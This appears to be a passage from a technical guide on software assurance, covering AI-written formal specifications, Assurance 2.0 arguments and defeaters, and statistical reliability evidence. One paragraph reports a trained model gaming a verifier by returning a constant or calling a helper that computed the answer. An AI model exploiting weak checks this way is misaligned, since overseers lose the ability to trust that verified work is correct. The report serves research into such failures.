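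Engineers can also test a specification on examples if they can turn it into an executable check. Correct examples alone are not enough, because a specification can accept all of them and still accept wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues added known-bad cases to their tests, using wrong answers from programs that competitors had broken in online programming contests and invalid inputs that the contest site had rejected. The share of specifications written by OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex that passed every test fell from 77 to 58 per cent.

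Mutation tools automatically make small changes that break a program, then run the verifier again. If the broken program still passes, the specification may be too loose. *MutDafny* (2025) gives the example of a program that should return the elements two arrays have in common. Its specification required every returned element to be in both arrays but didn't require every shared element to be returned, so a faulty version passed. *IronSpec* (2024) reports that sanity checks, small proofs about expected behaviour and mutation of the specification itself together exposed ten specification bugs across six real verified systems.

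A second specification can reveal faults that tests miss, because engineers can try to prove that the two are equivalent. In the VERINA study, random testing found 13 of the 16 problems in nine minutes, and comparison with separately generated specifications helped find the rest. But a second specification based on the first can repeat its mistakes. In *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), AI models wrote each postcondition in two forms, basing the second on the first. Attempts to prove that the forms agreed exposed errors in 31 of 3,037 problems, all of which had passed the tests and AI review. However, when an expert reviewed 300 of the problems, nine had the same misunderstanding in both forms.

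The program and its tests can partly serve as a second specification. Ji and Xu look for behaviour that both the code and the tests reflect but the specification doesn't require. Such behaviour strongly suggests that the specification has a gap.

### How well AI systems write specifications

Scores have risen quickly, but they depend heavily on the benchmark and its grading method. The table gives the share of tasks solved with one submitted specification, except in the last row, where grading also depends on finding proofs.

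| Benchmark | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA: 189 tasks in Lean | OpenAI o3: 52.3% | *VERINA* |
| VERINA, tested again in 2026 | Claude Opus 5: 77.8%; a specially trained model: 84.5% | Wang, Yuan and colleagues |
| AuXSpec-Test: 300 tasks in Lean | Claude Opus 5: 57.7%; the specially trained model: 65.7% | Wang, Yuan and colleagues |
| Verus-SpecBench: 581 tasks for Verus, a verifier for Rust | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 77.8%; two other leading models: 51.1% and 57.8% | Agarwal and colleagues |
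| HumanEval: 164 tasks in the proof assistant Rocq | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 28.0%; DeepSeek-V3.1: 1.2% | Yang and colleagues |

The low scores in Rocq are weak evidence about the quality of the specifications. To pass, a specification needed a machine-checked proof that it accepted every correct example, and the AI models often couldn't find one. Even for specifications written by experts, the best of six models found a proof only 30 per cent of the time.

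Other scores are probably too high. Wang, Yuan and colleagues reviewed 100 specifications that their trained models had written and their automatic checks had accepted, and found that ten were wrong. All of these benchmarks also use short, self-contained problems whose descriptions state nearly everything that matters. These problems require little of the tacit knowledge that Shaw describes, so success rates on real systems could be much lower.

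Writing a correct program is often easier for these models than specifying one. Agarwal and colleagues examined 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, and it could write a correct program for 153 of them. It was also unreliable at reviewing its own specifications, approving 49 of 191 faulty ones.

Specifications that are too weak are a common fault. *Re:Form* (2025) sorts 115 failures of a model trained to write Dafny, of which 60 had specifications that were too weak, 51 could not be verified and only four had trivial specifications. Trivial or missing specifications are more common in some other settings. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method for generating verified code. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of those had no postcondition, so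 it had checked properties such as termination but not whether the program gives the right answer. The example in the method's prompt had no postcondition either, so the result is evidence more about the "verified" label than about the model's ability.

Training can reward a model for exploiting weak specifications. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that earned rewards whenever a verifier accepted its code. One task's postcondition required only that the answer not be negative, so returning a constant satisfied it. Another specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

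A specification can also be vacuous because nothing satisfies its assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI system that had to formalise the false statement "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The system made *x* a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement became provable. Asking for one example that meets all the assumptions would have exposed the error.

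Copying is harder to detect, because a specification copied from the code will agree with it. If a function returns 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1, a specification requiring that result is easy to prove but provides no evidence that the formula is right. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models English requirements together with 903 faulty C programs, without mentioning the faults. The researchers could classify each model's specifications as faithful for only about a quarter of the programs. The faulty program passed verification in 185 of the 2,709 attempts, 111 times because the specification repeated the program's error and 74 times because it was too weak to expose it. The models may be more capable than these results suggest, because the researchers had turned off extended reasoning and their automatic checks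 could not classify many of the more complex specifications.

In the same study, having the model work out the expected behaviour from the requirement before it saw the code barely helped, raising the number of faithful specifications from 676 to 680. Adding rounds of revision, guided by the verifier and an AI judge, raised it to 799, still less than a third of the attempts. In these experiments the model still saw the faulty code before it finished the specification. A stricter separation would be to finalise the specification before showing the model the code.

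## Building the argument from claim to evidence

Once engineers have a precise claim, they must connect it to evidence through steps that a critic can check one at a time. Assurance 2.0 gives the most detailed instructions for doing this. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) sets out its rules.

### Five kinds of step

In most assurance cases, a step can take any form, but Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of step, called blocks. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) derived the blocks from the structure of real cases.

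The examples here extend the hospital's log-in system. Suppose a gateway program now sits in front of the password checker and blocks a user name for the rest of the day after five wrong guesses.

| Step | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "The system resists guessing" becomes "nobody gets more than five wrong guesses a day at any account" |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with one about another property, or another description of the system, that ensures it | "The installed program meets the specification" rests on "the source code meets the specification" |
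| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts, such as components, hazards or periods of time | The claim about the guessing limit rests on one claim about the gateway and one about the checker |
| Calculation | Works out a value from other values | "A reply takes at most 0.4 seconds" rests on limits of 0.1 seconds for the gateway and 0.3 for the checker |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to direct evidence | "The gateway passed all 2,000 tests" rests on the test records |

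A typical argument starts with concretion, moves down through substitutions from general descriptions of the system to the code, and ends in evidence. Decomposition and calculation can come wherever the argument branches. Every branch has to end in evidence, a stated assumption or a residual doubt. Each step needs a written justification of why the parent claim follows. Because there are only five kinds of step, engineers can list the common mistakes for each and check every step against the list.

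### Why a step should be deductive

A step is deductive if its subclaims, when all true, guarantee the parent claim, and inductive if they only make it likely. Bloomfield and Rushby object that every inductive step contains an "anonymous doubt". Something could make the parent claim false even though every subclaim is true, but nobody has named it, so nobody can investigate it.

The argument "each component is secure, so the system is secure" can fail even when every component meets its specification, because two components may treat the same input differently. Suppose the hospital's gateway correctly blocks any user name after five wrong guesses in a day, and the checker correctly accepts only matching passwords. The checker ignores capital letters in user names, so "Anna" and "ANNA" are the same account, but the gateway counts them as two different names. A four-letter name can be capitalized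 in 16 ways, which gives an attacker 80 guesses a day instead of five. An eight-letter name gives 1,280.

A side-claim can close the gap. Here it might be: "Requests reach the checker only through the gateway, both programs identify users in the same way, and no other interaction between them can defeat the limit." The step then has the form

side-claim and all subclaims → parent claim.

Logically, the side-claim is another subclaim, but writing it separately draws attention to the conditions the step depends on. The engineers must then find evidence for it, such as network settings that stop anyone from bypassing the gateway and a comparison of how the two programs treat user names. The comparison would reveal the fault, and the developers could fix it by converting every name to lower case before counting guesses.

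A careless author could defeat the purpose by writing "if the components are secure, so is the system" as the side-claim. That makes the step deductive but gives a critic no information about what could go wrong. Even the better version ends with a claim about "no other interaction", which is hard to establish. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that engineers who suspect a gap but can't yet describe it add an unsupported side-claim that "something" is missing, as a reminder to return to the step.

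### From something measured to something useful

Assurance 2.0 uses evidence in two steps. An evidence incorporation step establishes a claim about something measured, which describes what the engineers observed. A substitution step then leads from that claim to a claim about something useful, which states what the observation means for the system.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for example, measures how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in a program. Aviation guidelines require it for the most critical software. Suppose the hospital's system opens a patient's record only if the password matches and the account is active. To cover this decision, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the password wrong, and one with only the account inactive.

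The measured claim might be "tests based on the requirements achieved full MC/DC coverage", and the useful claim might be "the program contains no unreachable code". The first supports the second because unreachable code would never run during the tests, so it would leave a gap in the coverage.

The same coverage measurement gives weaker support to the claim that the program has no unintended functions. Because the engineers derived the tests from the requirements, code that serves no requirement will often show up as a coverage gap too. But suppose a programmer added a line that writes every correct password to a log file. The line runs whenever someone logs in successfully, so coverage is complete, and a test that checks only whether the login was accepted passes. Inferring this useful claim from coverage would need a side-claim that the test oracle checks everything the program does.

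Separating the two claims can also expose a badly worded measurement. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any program will eventually pass 1,000 tests if nobody counts the failures, so a report that a program "passed 1,000 tests" is not enough to show reliability. The measured claim needs to be that the program passed 1,000 tests in a row and failed no others.

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald concluded that American aircraft needed armour on the engine, although damaged aircraft returned with fewer bullet holes per square foot there (1.11) than in the fuselage (1.73). The figures seemed to favour armouring the fuselage, but they came only from aircraft that had survived. Wald reasoned that aircraft hit in the engine were not coming back.

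### Reusable theories and templates

The link between coverage and unreachable code is the same for every program, so there is little sense in arguing for it again in each assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting such reasoning into an assurance theory, a separate document that explains a method, what it can establish and under what conditions. Experts review the theory once, and an author who uses it then has to show only that it suits the system and that its conditions hold.

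A theory can include a template, which is a ready-made sub-case with blanks. For example, a template for requirements written in CLEAR, a notation from Honeywell, has the top claim "requirements for *x* are correct", and an author can replace *x* with the name of a safety monitor for a small drone. The author first checks the template's precondition, "requirements for *x* are written in CLEAR", to avoid wasting effort on an unsuitable template. Some other tools treat a template as just a diagram to copy, so the author has to justify the result from scratch.

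Bloomfield and Rushby want standards bodies to publish theories instead of guidelines. This would save effort and spread good arguments, but an error in a popular theory would affect every case that relied on it.

Formal verification needs a small sub-case of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, keep the proof itself outside the argument and use its result as evidence. Suppose the hospital's developers say that they have formally verified the checker. The measured claim is that a proof assistant accepted a particular proof file. The useful claim is that the source code of release 4.2 meets its specification. Getting from one to the other requires several more claims:

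- The proof is about the source code of release 4.2 and the current specification.
- The proof has no gaps, such as steps that the developers told the proof assistant to assume.
- The proof assistant accepts only valid proofs.
- The proof's model of the programming language matches how the code behaves.

Other parts of the case need to address whether the specification is the right one and whether the installed program behaves like the source code.

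### Recording doubts as the case grows

Engineers can attach a defeater to any part of the argument. In the hospital's case, "a tester made 80 guesses at Anna's account in one day" would rebut the claim about the limit, and "the gateway and the checker may identify users differently" would undercut the step that leads to that claim. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) also describes undermining defeaters, which challenge the evidence. For the hospital, one would be "some entries are missing from the gateway's test log".

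In Assurance 2.0, attaching a defeater immediately makes the affected claim "unsupported", along with every claim that depends on it. The engineers then investigate the defeater, in a sub-case if necessary. The claim becomes supported again once they have refuted the defeater, fixed the problem or accepted it as a residual doubt.

Even a confirmed defeater usually leaves the claim unsupported rather than false. If the two programs do identify users differently, the hospital's argument fails, but some other safeguard might still stop an attacker after five guesses. Likewise, if a subclaim is false, its parent claim could still be true for another reason.

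Resolved defeaters are worth keeping, since later reviewers may have the same doubts. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for each defeater, the assumptions behind it and its possible impact. A good record also explains why the defeater was dismissed, so that a reviewer can reopen the question if circumstances change.

People who build a system tend to look for evidence in its favour. One remedy is a counter-case, in which a separate team argues that the top claim is false. The team needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

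Eliminative argumentation goes further and makes refuting doubts the main argument. In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed establishing a scientific theory by ruling out the reasons it might be false. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein adapted the idea for assurance cases. Engineers try to refute the claim that a system is unsafe instead of arguing that it is safe. They have used this approach for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN.

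Assurance 2.0 allows authors to establish a claim by refuting its exact defeater, which is the precise negation of the claim. Refuting any other kind of defeater only removes one objection, so the number of refuted defeaters is a poor measure of progress. Authors can also inflate that number with trivial variations on the same doubt.

### When to stop looking for doubts

Engineers could keep raising doubts forever, so they need a rule for when to stop. Assurance 2.0 uses indefeasibility, a standard from the philosophy of knowledge. A justification is indefeasible if no new information would change the conclusion. Philosophers developed the standard to deal with beliefs that are true by luck. For example, tests might lead a team to believe its program is safe, when the team unknowingly ran them on the wrong version. If the program happens to be safe, the belief is true, but learning about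 the mistake would take away the team's reason for believing it.

Nobody can know all future information, so Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* requires only that the engineers can't imagine any information that would change their minds. In practice, they stop when they have searched thoroughly for defeaters and have either resolved each one they found or knowingly accepted it as a small enough risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that the order of investigation greatly affects how much work this takes, so it makes sense to start with the doubts most likely to invalidate the case.

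The weakness of this rule is that unimaginative engineers can satisfy it sooner than imaginative ones. As with searches for vulnerabilities, finding nothing is weak evidence if the searchers are unskilled. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want reviewers to judge the search by its method and diligence, as they would judge a hazard analysis.

### Must the argument be deductive?

Many assurance cases don't meet the deductive standard. According to *CoDefeater* (2024), subclaims typically support their parent claim without making it certain. Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, had already called for arguments that approach the standards of mathematical proof, even if their evidence is uncertain. Bloomfield and Rushby call the approach of Assurance 2.0 "natural language deductivism". The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the phrase to criticise people who force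 everyday arguments into the form of logical proof, but Bloomfield and Rushby say they adopt it "with pride".

The main argument for inductive steps is that nobody can be certain about a real system. For example, nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Adding the side-claim "all hazards have been listed" makes the step deductive, but the side-claim is as doubtful as the original step. A diagram full of valid steps could also make readers more confident than the evidence justifies.

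Doubts are easier to investigate when they are stated. If the subclaims support the parent claim without establishing it, either the reasoning is wrong or a subclaim is missing, and the author should find out which. Bloomfield and Rushby require premises to be "reasonable or plausible" and tolerate inductive steps where nothing better is possible, so they don't claim certainty.

The practical disagreement is therefore fairly narrow. Both sides accept that doubts remain, but they differ on whether authors must write down the condition that would make each step valid. For software, writing it down seems worth the effort, because faults like the hospital's often lie in conditions that nobody thought to state. However, there is little direct evidence that more rigorous arguments lead to better decisions. *Automatic instantiation of assurance cases from patterns using large language models* (Odu,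 Belle and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 survey of twenty studies that proposed formal assurance arguments. Most of the studies speculated about the benefits without demonstrating them.

More recently, Bloomfield (2026), one of the method's authors, has drawn on the philosopher Catherine Elgin to argue in *Understanding* that long lists of claims that must all be true can weaken confidence in the overall judgement. People need theories that explain how the claims fit together. This partly conflicts with repairing arguments by adding side-claims, although reusable theories reduce the number of side-claims each author has to write.

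### What AI tools can draft

An assurance case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). AI therefore looks well suited to filling in templates and finding documents.

Odu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo on templates for four systems. They rewrote each template as logical rules and tried eight prompts that gave the models different amounts of help. Five attempts per prompt produced 320 cases, which they compared with existing reference cases. The table gives GPT-4o's median scores for similarity of meaning, where 1 means identical.

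| System | No template | Template only | Template, guide to the notation and facts about the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which helps drones avoid collisions | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| BlueROV2, an underwater robot | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| GPCA, an infusion pump | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| IM Software | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The template alone was far from enough for three of the systems. The researchers took the facts from publications describing the systems, so the models had to search much less than an engineer would on a real project.

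A high similarity score also doesn't show that an argument is valid. Changing "all hazards" to "most hazards" would barely affect the score but could make the argument invalid. The models had particular trouble when a template allowed "one or more" branches, sometimes producing the wrong number or repeating the same claim. If a branch is missing, the safety case could omit a hazard. Odu and colleagues recommend that people and models draft cases together. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

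*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that finds the evidence. The researchers applied it to a wildfire monitoring system made by the company Catalink, which the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires to assess the product's security itself. For each legal requirement, the agent searched the company's design documents, test reports and audit records, refined its searches based on what it found, and then wrote a case. The model ran locally, so confidential documents stayed under the researchers' control.

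The agent wrote 70 cases covering seven requirements. Of their 356 items of evidence, 307 (86 per cent) cited a company document or other record. The other 49 may point to gaps in the company's documentation. Ikhwantri and colleagues point out that the 86 per cent measures whether a reader can trace the evidence, not whether the evidence is correct. In Assurance 2.0 terms, a citation may help to support a measured claim, but someone still has to show that the measured claim leads to the useful claim. The study covered only one product.

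AI can help look for defeaters too. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls such tools promising but says they cover a limited range of doubts and still depend on human judgement. Other tools check whether the claims in a case are consistent. In experiments that Bloomfield and Rushby took part in, language models translated claims into a standard form that names an object, a property and an environment, so that logic software could analyse them.

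Bloomfield warns that AI may produce coherent assurance cases that nobody understands, and that reviewers may think they understand the system because the writing is fluent. He proposes that each person involved in a decision write a "Personal Understanding Statement", which others can challenge. An engineer at the hospital, for instance, might have to explain without the AI's help why a sixth wrong guess can't get through.

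## Testing and operating history as statistical evidence

Many branches of an assurance case end in a record of the program running without failure. Such a record can support a claim about how often the program will fail in future, and engineers can calculate how strongly it does so.

### The 3/p rule

Suppose a program fails on each randomly chosen input with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it handles *n* inputs in a row correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find how many successes count against a failure probability of *p*, set that chance to 5 per cent:

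(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The last step works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For *p* = 1 in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 tests and the rule gives 30,000.

After that many successes, engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. A program with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or more would have failed at least once in at least 95 of every 100 such test campaigns. The probability that this program meets the target may differ from 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe beforehand. If they decide in advance to tolerate one failure, they need about 4.7/*p* tests, or 47,000 here.

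The rule is practical for modest claims. To support its claim that the password checker answers at least 999 of 1,000 ordinary log-ins correctly and on time, the hospital needs about 3,000 random log-ins with none slow or failed. For self-driving cars, the distance required is daunting. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its fatal accident rate is no higher.

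### A billion hours

American and European rules require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operating life of all aircraft of that type, or about one failure per billion flight hours. Two 1993 papers showed that testing can't establish a rate that low.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the requirement itself reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems. They then imagined an observer who begins with no opinion about the failure rate and watches the software run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For this observer,

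chance of surviving *t* more hours = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half, so an observer must see a billion failure-free hours, roughly 115,000 years, to have even odds of a billion more. Bloomfield and Rushby add that this would still take over 100 years with 1,000 copies running at once. The 3/*p* rule requires three times as much testing because it is set for 95 per cent confidence.

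Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion with classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

Both papers also examined ways around the problem, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. But the bugs that cause the most frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves reliability less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was about 70 times. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from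 six experimental programs. Even if it continued all the way to the target, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote on each output. If the versions failed independently, a few moderately reliable programs could make a very reliable system. But in experiments, they failed together much more often than independence would imply. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every team. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates.

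Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who wants very high assurance from a feasible amount of testing must start with very strong beliefs. In their example, an observer who will test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million failure-free hours essentially has to believe in the million hours already. Airliners nevertheless have a good safety record, partly because their engineers have grounds for confidence before testing begins.

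### Adding prior confidence

Suppose engineers are 95 per cent confident, before testing, that a program contains no critical fault. If they are right, it will never fail critically. If it does have a fault, it fails with some unknown probability *q* in each hour. Writing *P* for the prior confidence, the chance that a program which has survived *n* hours will survive 10*n* more is

[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)¹¹ⁿ] ÷ [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ].

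The numerator is the probability of surviving all 11*n* hours, and the denominator is the probability of surviving the first *n*. Nobody knows *q*, and expert guesses about it are hard to defend. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids guessing by using the value of *q* that gives the most pessimistic answer. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) shows how to do this for a program that may be free of faults.

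Let *x* = (1 − *q*)ⁿ, the chance that a faulty program survives the first *n* hours. With *P* = 0.95, dividing top and bottom by 0.05 gives

*R*(*x*) = (19 + *x*¹¹) ÷ (19 + *x*).

If *x* is 0, a faulty program would certainly have failed already, so survival proves that this one is sound and *R* = 1. If *x* is 1, the fault never causes a failure, and *R* is again 1. The minimum lies in between, where the slope of *R* is zero:

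11*x*¹⁰(19 + *x*) = 19 + *x*¹¹, or 209*x*¹⁰ + 10*x*¹¹ = 19.

The solution is *x* ≈ 0.784, which gives *R* ≈ 0.964. So *n* failure-free hours support at least a 96 per cent chance of running for another 10*n* hours without failure, however often a fault, if present, would cause failures.

For *n* = 1,000, the worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in 4,100 hours. Such a fault has a 78 per cent chance of causing no failure in the first 1,000 hours and a 91 per cent chance of causing one in the next 10,000. A fault that causes failures more often would probably have caused one already, and a fault that causes them less often would do less harm.

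The engineers might instead think that several values of *q* are possible. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that this can't make the answer worse. Any spread of values can be compared with the single value that gives a faulty program the same average chance of surviving the first *n* hours. The formula's denominator is the same in both cases. Its numerator depends on the average of *x*¹¹, which is never less than the eleventh power of the average of *x*, so the single value gives the lowest result.

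The same method gives these worst-case chances of surviving further operation after *n* failure-free hours:

| Prior confidence in no critical fault | Next *n* hours | Next 10*n* hours | Next 100*n* hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 51.6% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

Testing adds a lot to a forecast of the software's reliability in the near future but little to one for the distant future, where the guarantee falls back towards the confidence held before testing.

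Assumptions that look pessimistic can produce optimistic answers. An engineer might assume that, if the program is faulty, every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The average is then one half, which seems very harsh. But a program that bad would almost certainly fail early, so 1,000 successful tests nearly rule out a fault. With 95 per cent prior confidence that the program is fault-free, the calculated chance of passing 10,000 more tests is 99.995 per cent, whereas the lowest chance consistent with the same confidence and test results is 96.4 per cent. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that no set of prior beliefs is the worst case for every question, so engineers must find the minimum separately for each claim.

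Assuming less about software's failure probability before testing can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) examines a claim that software has about a 99 per cent chance of handling its next 46 demands without failure. When all failure probabilities were treated as equally likely before testing, the claim required 4,602 failure-free demands. A second analysis kept only the total probability that this assumption gives to each of three broad ranges of failure probability, and took the worst case within each range. One choice of ranges raised the requirement to 46,861.

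### The probability of perfection

Researchers call the prior confidence in this calculation the "probability of perfection", or of fault-freeness. A program is "perfect" in this sense if it has no fault that could cause the kind of failure the claim covers, even if it has ugly menus and spelling mistakes.

This probability can greatly reduce the testing needed for moderate claims. If a program is faulty with probability 1 − *P* and a faulty program fails on a demand with probability *f*, the overall chance of failure is *f*(1 − *P*). According to Bloomfield and Rushby, early nuclear regulators in effect assumed that software was faulty and typically asked for testing to show a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 demands by the 3/*p* rule. With 90 per cent confidence in perfection, testing would need to show a failure probability below only 1 in 100 to meet the same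 overall target, which takes about 300 demands.

The difficult part is justifying the 90 or 95 per cent. A developer might point to earlier products made in the same way, or to verification methods known to catch most faults. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, starting from ignorance, *n* successes in *n* projects justify a probability of only (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) that the next will succeed. Reaching 95 per cent takes 18 successes and no failures, on projects similar enough to the new one to count as evidence. Even then, nobody can be certain that those 18 products were free of faults. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest claiming "quasi-fault-freeness" instead of perfection, meaning a failure probability so small that it hardly matters over the period in question. They admit that few organisations have the data to support either claim.

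A single relevant failure invalidates the argument, because a perfect program can't fail. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength, since engineers would normally withdraw and investigate a supposedly perfect product after such a failure.

A small chance that the prior argument is wrong can also account for nearly all the risk. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which 90 per cent of new airliner types have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, while the other 10 per cent have a 1 in 100 chance. A passenger on a newly certified type faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the risk falls to about 1.5 in 10 million, because a type with the higher accident rate would almost certainly have had an accident by then.

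### Extending assurance as the fleet grows

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that when an airliner enters service, assurance is needed only for the first few months and the first few aircraft, not for the fleet's entire lifetime of 100 million flights or more. If those months pass safely, the experience supports assurance for a longer period with more aircraft, and so on. They suggest that around 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to begin.

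Bishop and colleagues worked out how fast a fleet can grow under this scheme. They define a "confidence horizon" as the amount of future operation for which the chance of no accident stays above a chosen level. With 92 per cent prior confidence and a required level of 95 per cent, the horizon is five times the operation completed so far. A fleet of constant size that has run safely for two months therefore has a horizon of another ten months.

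A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. Reaching six times the first year's operation (the original amount plus five times more) therefore takes √6, or about 2.45, years from the start. The horizon after one year is about 17 months, instead of the five years it would be for a fleet of constant size. Sudden expansion shortens it further. In one example, a fourfold increase in production after five years cuts the horizon from 7.2 years to 4.5.

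This approach limits the risk at each stage but can't remove it from the first, when the safety of the people exposed depends almost entirely on the prior argument. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) uses the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how badly such an argument can fail. Bloomfield and Rushby respond that Boeing had not followed established safety requirements and that oversight was weak. Their response defends the mathematics, but anyone who claims a prior confidence of 95 per cent has to allow for the chance that somebody ignored the rules.

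### Four assumptions behind the numbers

The calculations depend on a sound oracle, meaning a reliable way to judge whether each output is correct, because any failure it misses is counted as a success. If the oracle detects only half of all failures, the program must pass 60,000 tests instead of 30,000. If it can't recognise some kind of failure at all, no number of tests will reveal it. Butler and Finelli point out that judging an answer can also take much longer than producing it.

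If a safety monitor makes a self-driving car brake and nothing goes wrong, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking to judge whether it was necessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) also shows that if a log records failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, even cautious use of the data can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

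**The right operational profile.** An operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that software receives in real use. Suppose the hospital's checker fails on 1 per cent of user names with accented letters. If one name in 1,000 has an accent, the failure probability is 1 in 100,000, and 30,000 random tests will probably miss the fault. At a hospital where a fifth of names have accents, the same program would fail on average once in 500 log-ins.

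This assumption does not hold at all for security, because attackers choose their inputs, which also limits fuzzing estimates. The 30,000 successful log-ins therefore support the hospital's claim about ordinary users but provide almost no evidence for its claim that no attacker can get in with a wrong password. Attackers' inputs can also change overnight when somebody publishes a flaw. Confidence that the program has no such flaw does carry over to hostile use if the range of possible inputs and the required responses stay the same, but that confidence has to come from something other than the statistics of ordinary use.

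Strictly, a program's history counts as evidence only while the software is unchanged, since even a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed in 1997 that, after a repair, it is more conservative to keep the failure on record and assume the repair achieved nothing than to start the count again. Under this approach, one failure raises the total in the 4,602-demand example to 9,229, according to Salako and Muhammad.

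Frequent changes by AI systems leave little time to collect evidence about any version. Suppose 1,000 copies of a program run continuously without failure. With monthly releases, the 3/*p* rule can exclude a failure rate above about one in 240,000 hours for each version. With daily releases, the limit is one in 8,000 hours, and with hourly releases, one in about 330. Changes also reduce the prior confidence. If each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding a critical fault, 95 per cent confidence falls to 90 per cent after 50 changes, unless new verification restores it. For robots that revise their own learning procedures, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording which version of each component every safety check covered, and marking a check as stale when that component changes.

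**Independent trials.** A flight controller that reads its sensors ten times a second processes 30,000 inputs in 50 minutes. Those readings are nearly all alike, so they are closer to one test than to 30,000. Engineers can reduce this dependence by counting each flight as one trial, but consecutive flights may still share a route, a crew and the weather. Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that even small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

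### Arguments from "proven in use"

Companies often argue that a component is reliable because it has been in use for years. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, both allow such "proven in use" arguments. Operating history has advantages over testing because it comes from actual use, and a popular product can accumulate more hours than any laboratory could run.

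All four assumptions still apply to service records, which often violate them. Customers don't report every failure, and the record may combine several versions. The new use may also differ from the old. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The rocket broke up less than a minute after launch because its greater horizontal speed produced a number too large for the software to convert. A good record can also end abruptly. Littlewood and Strigini note that American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

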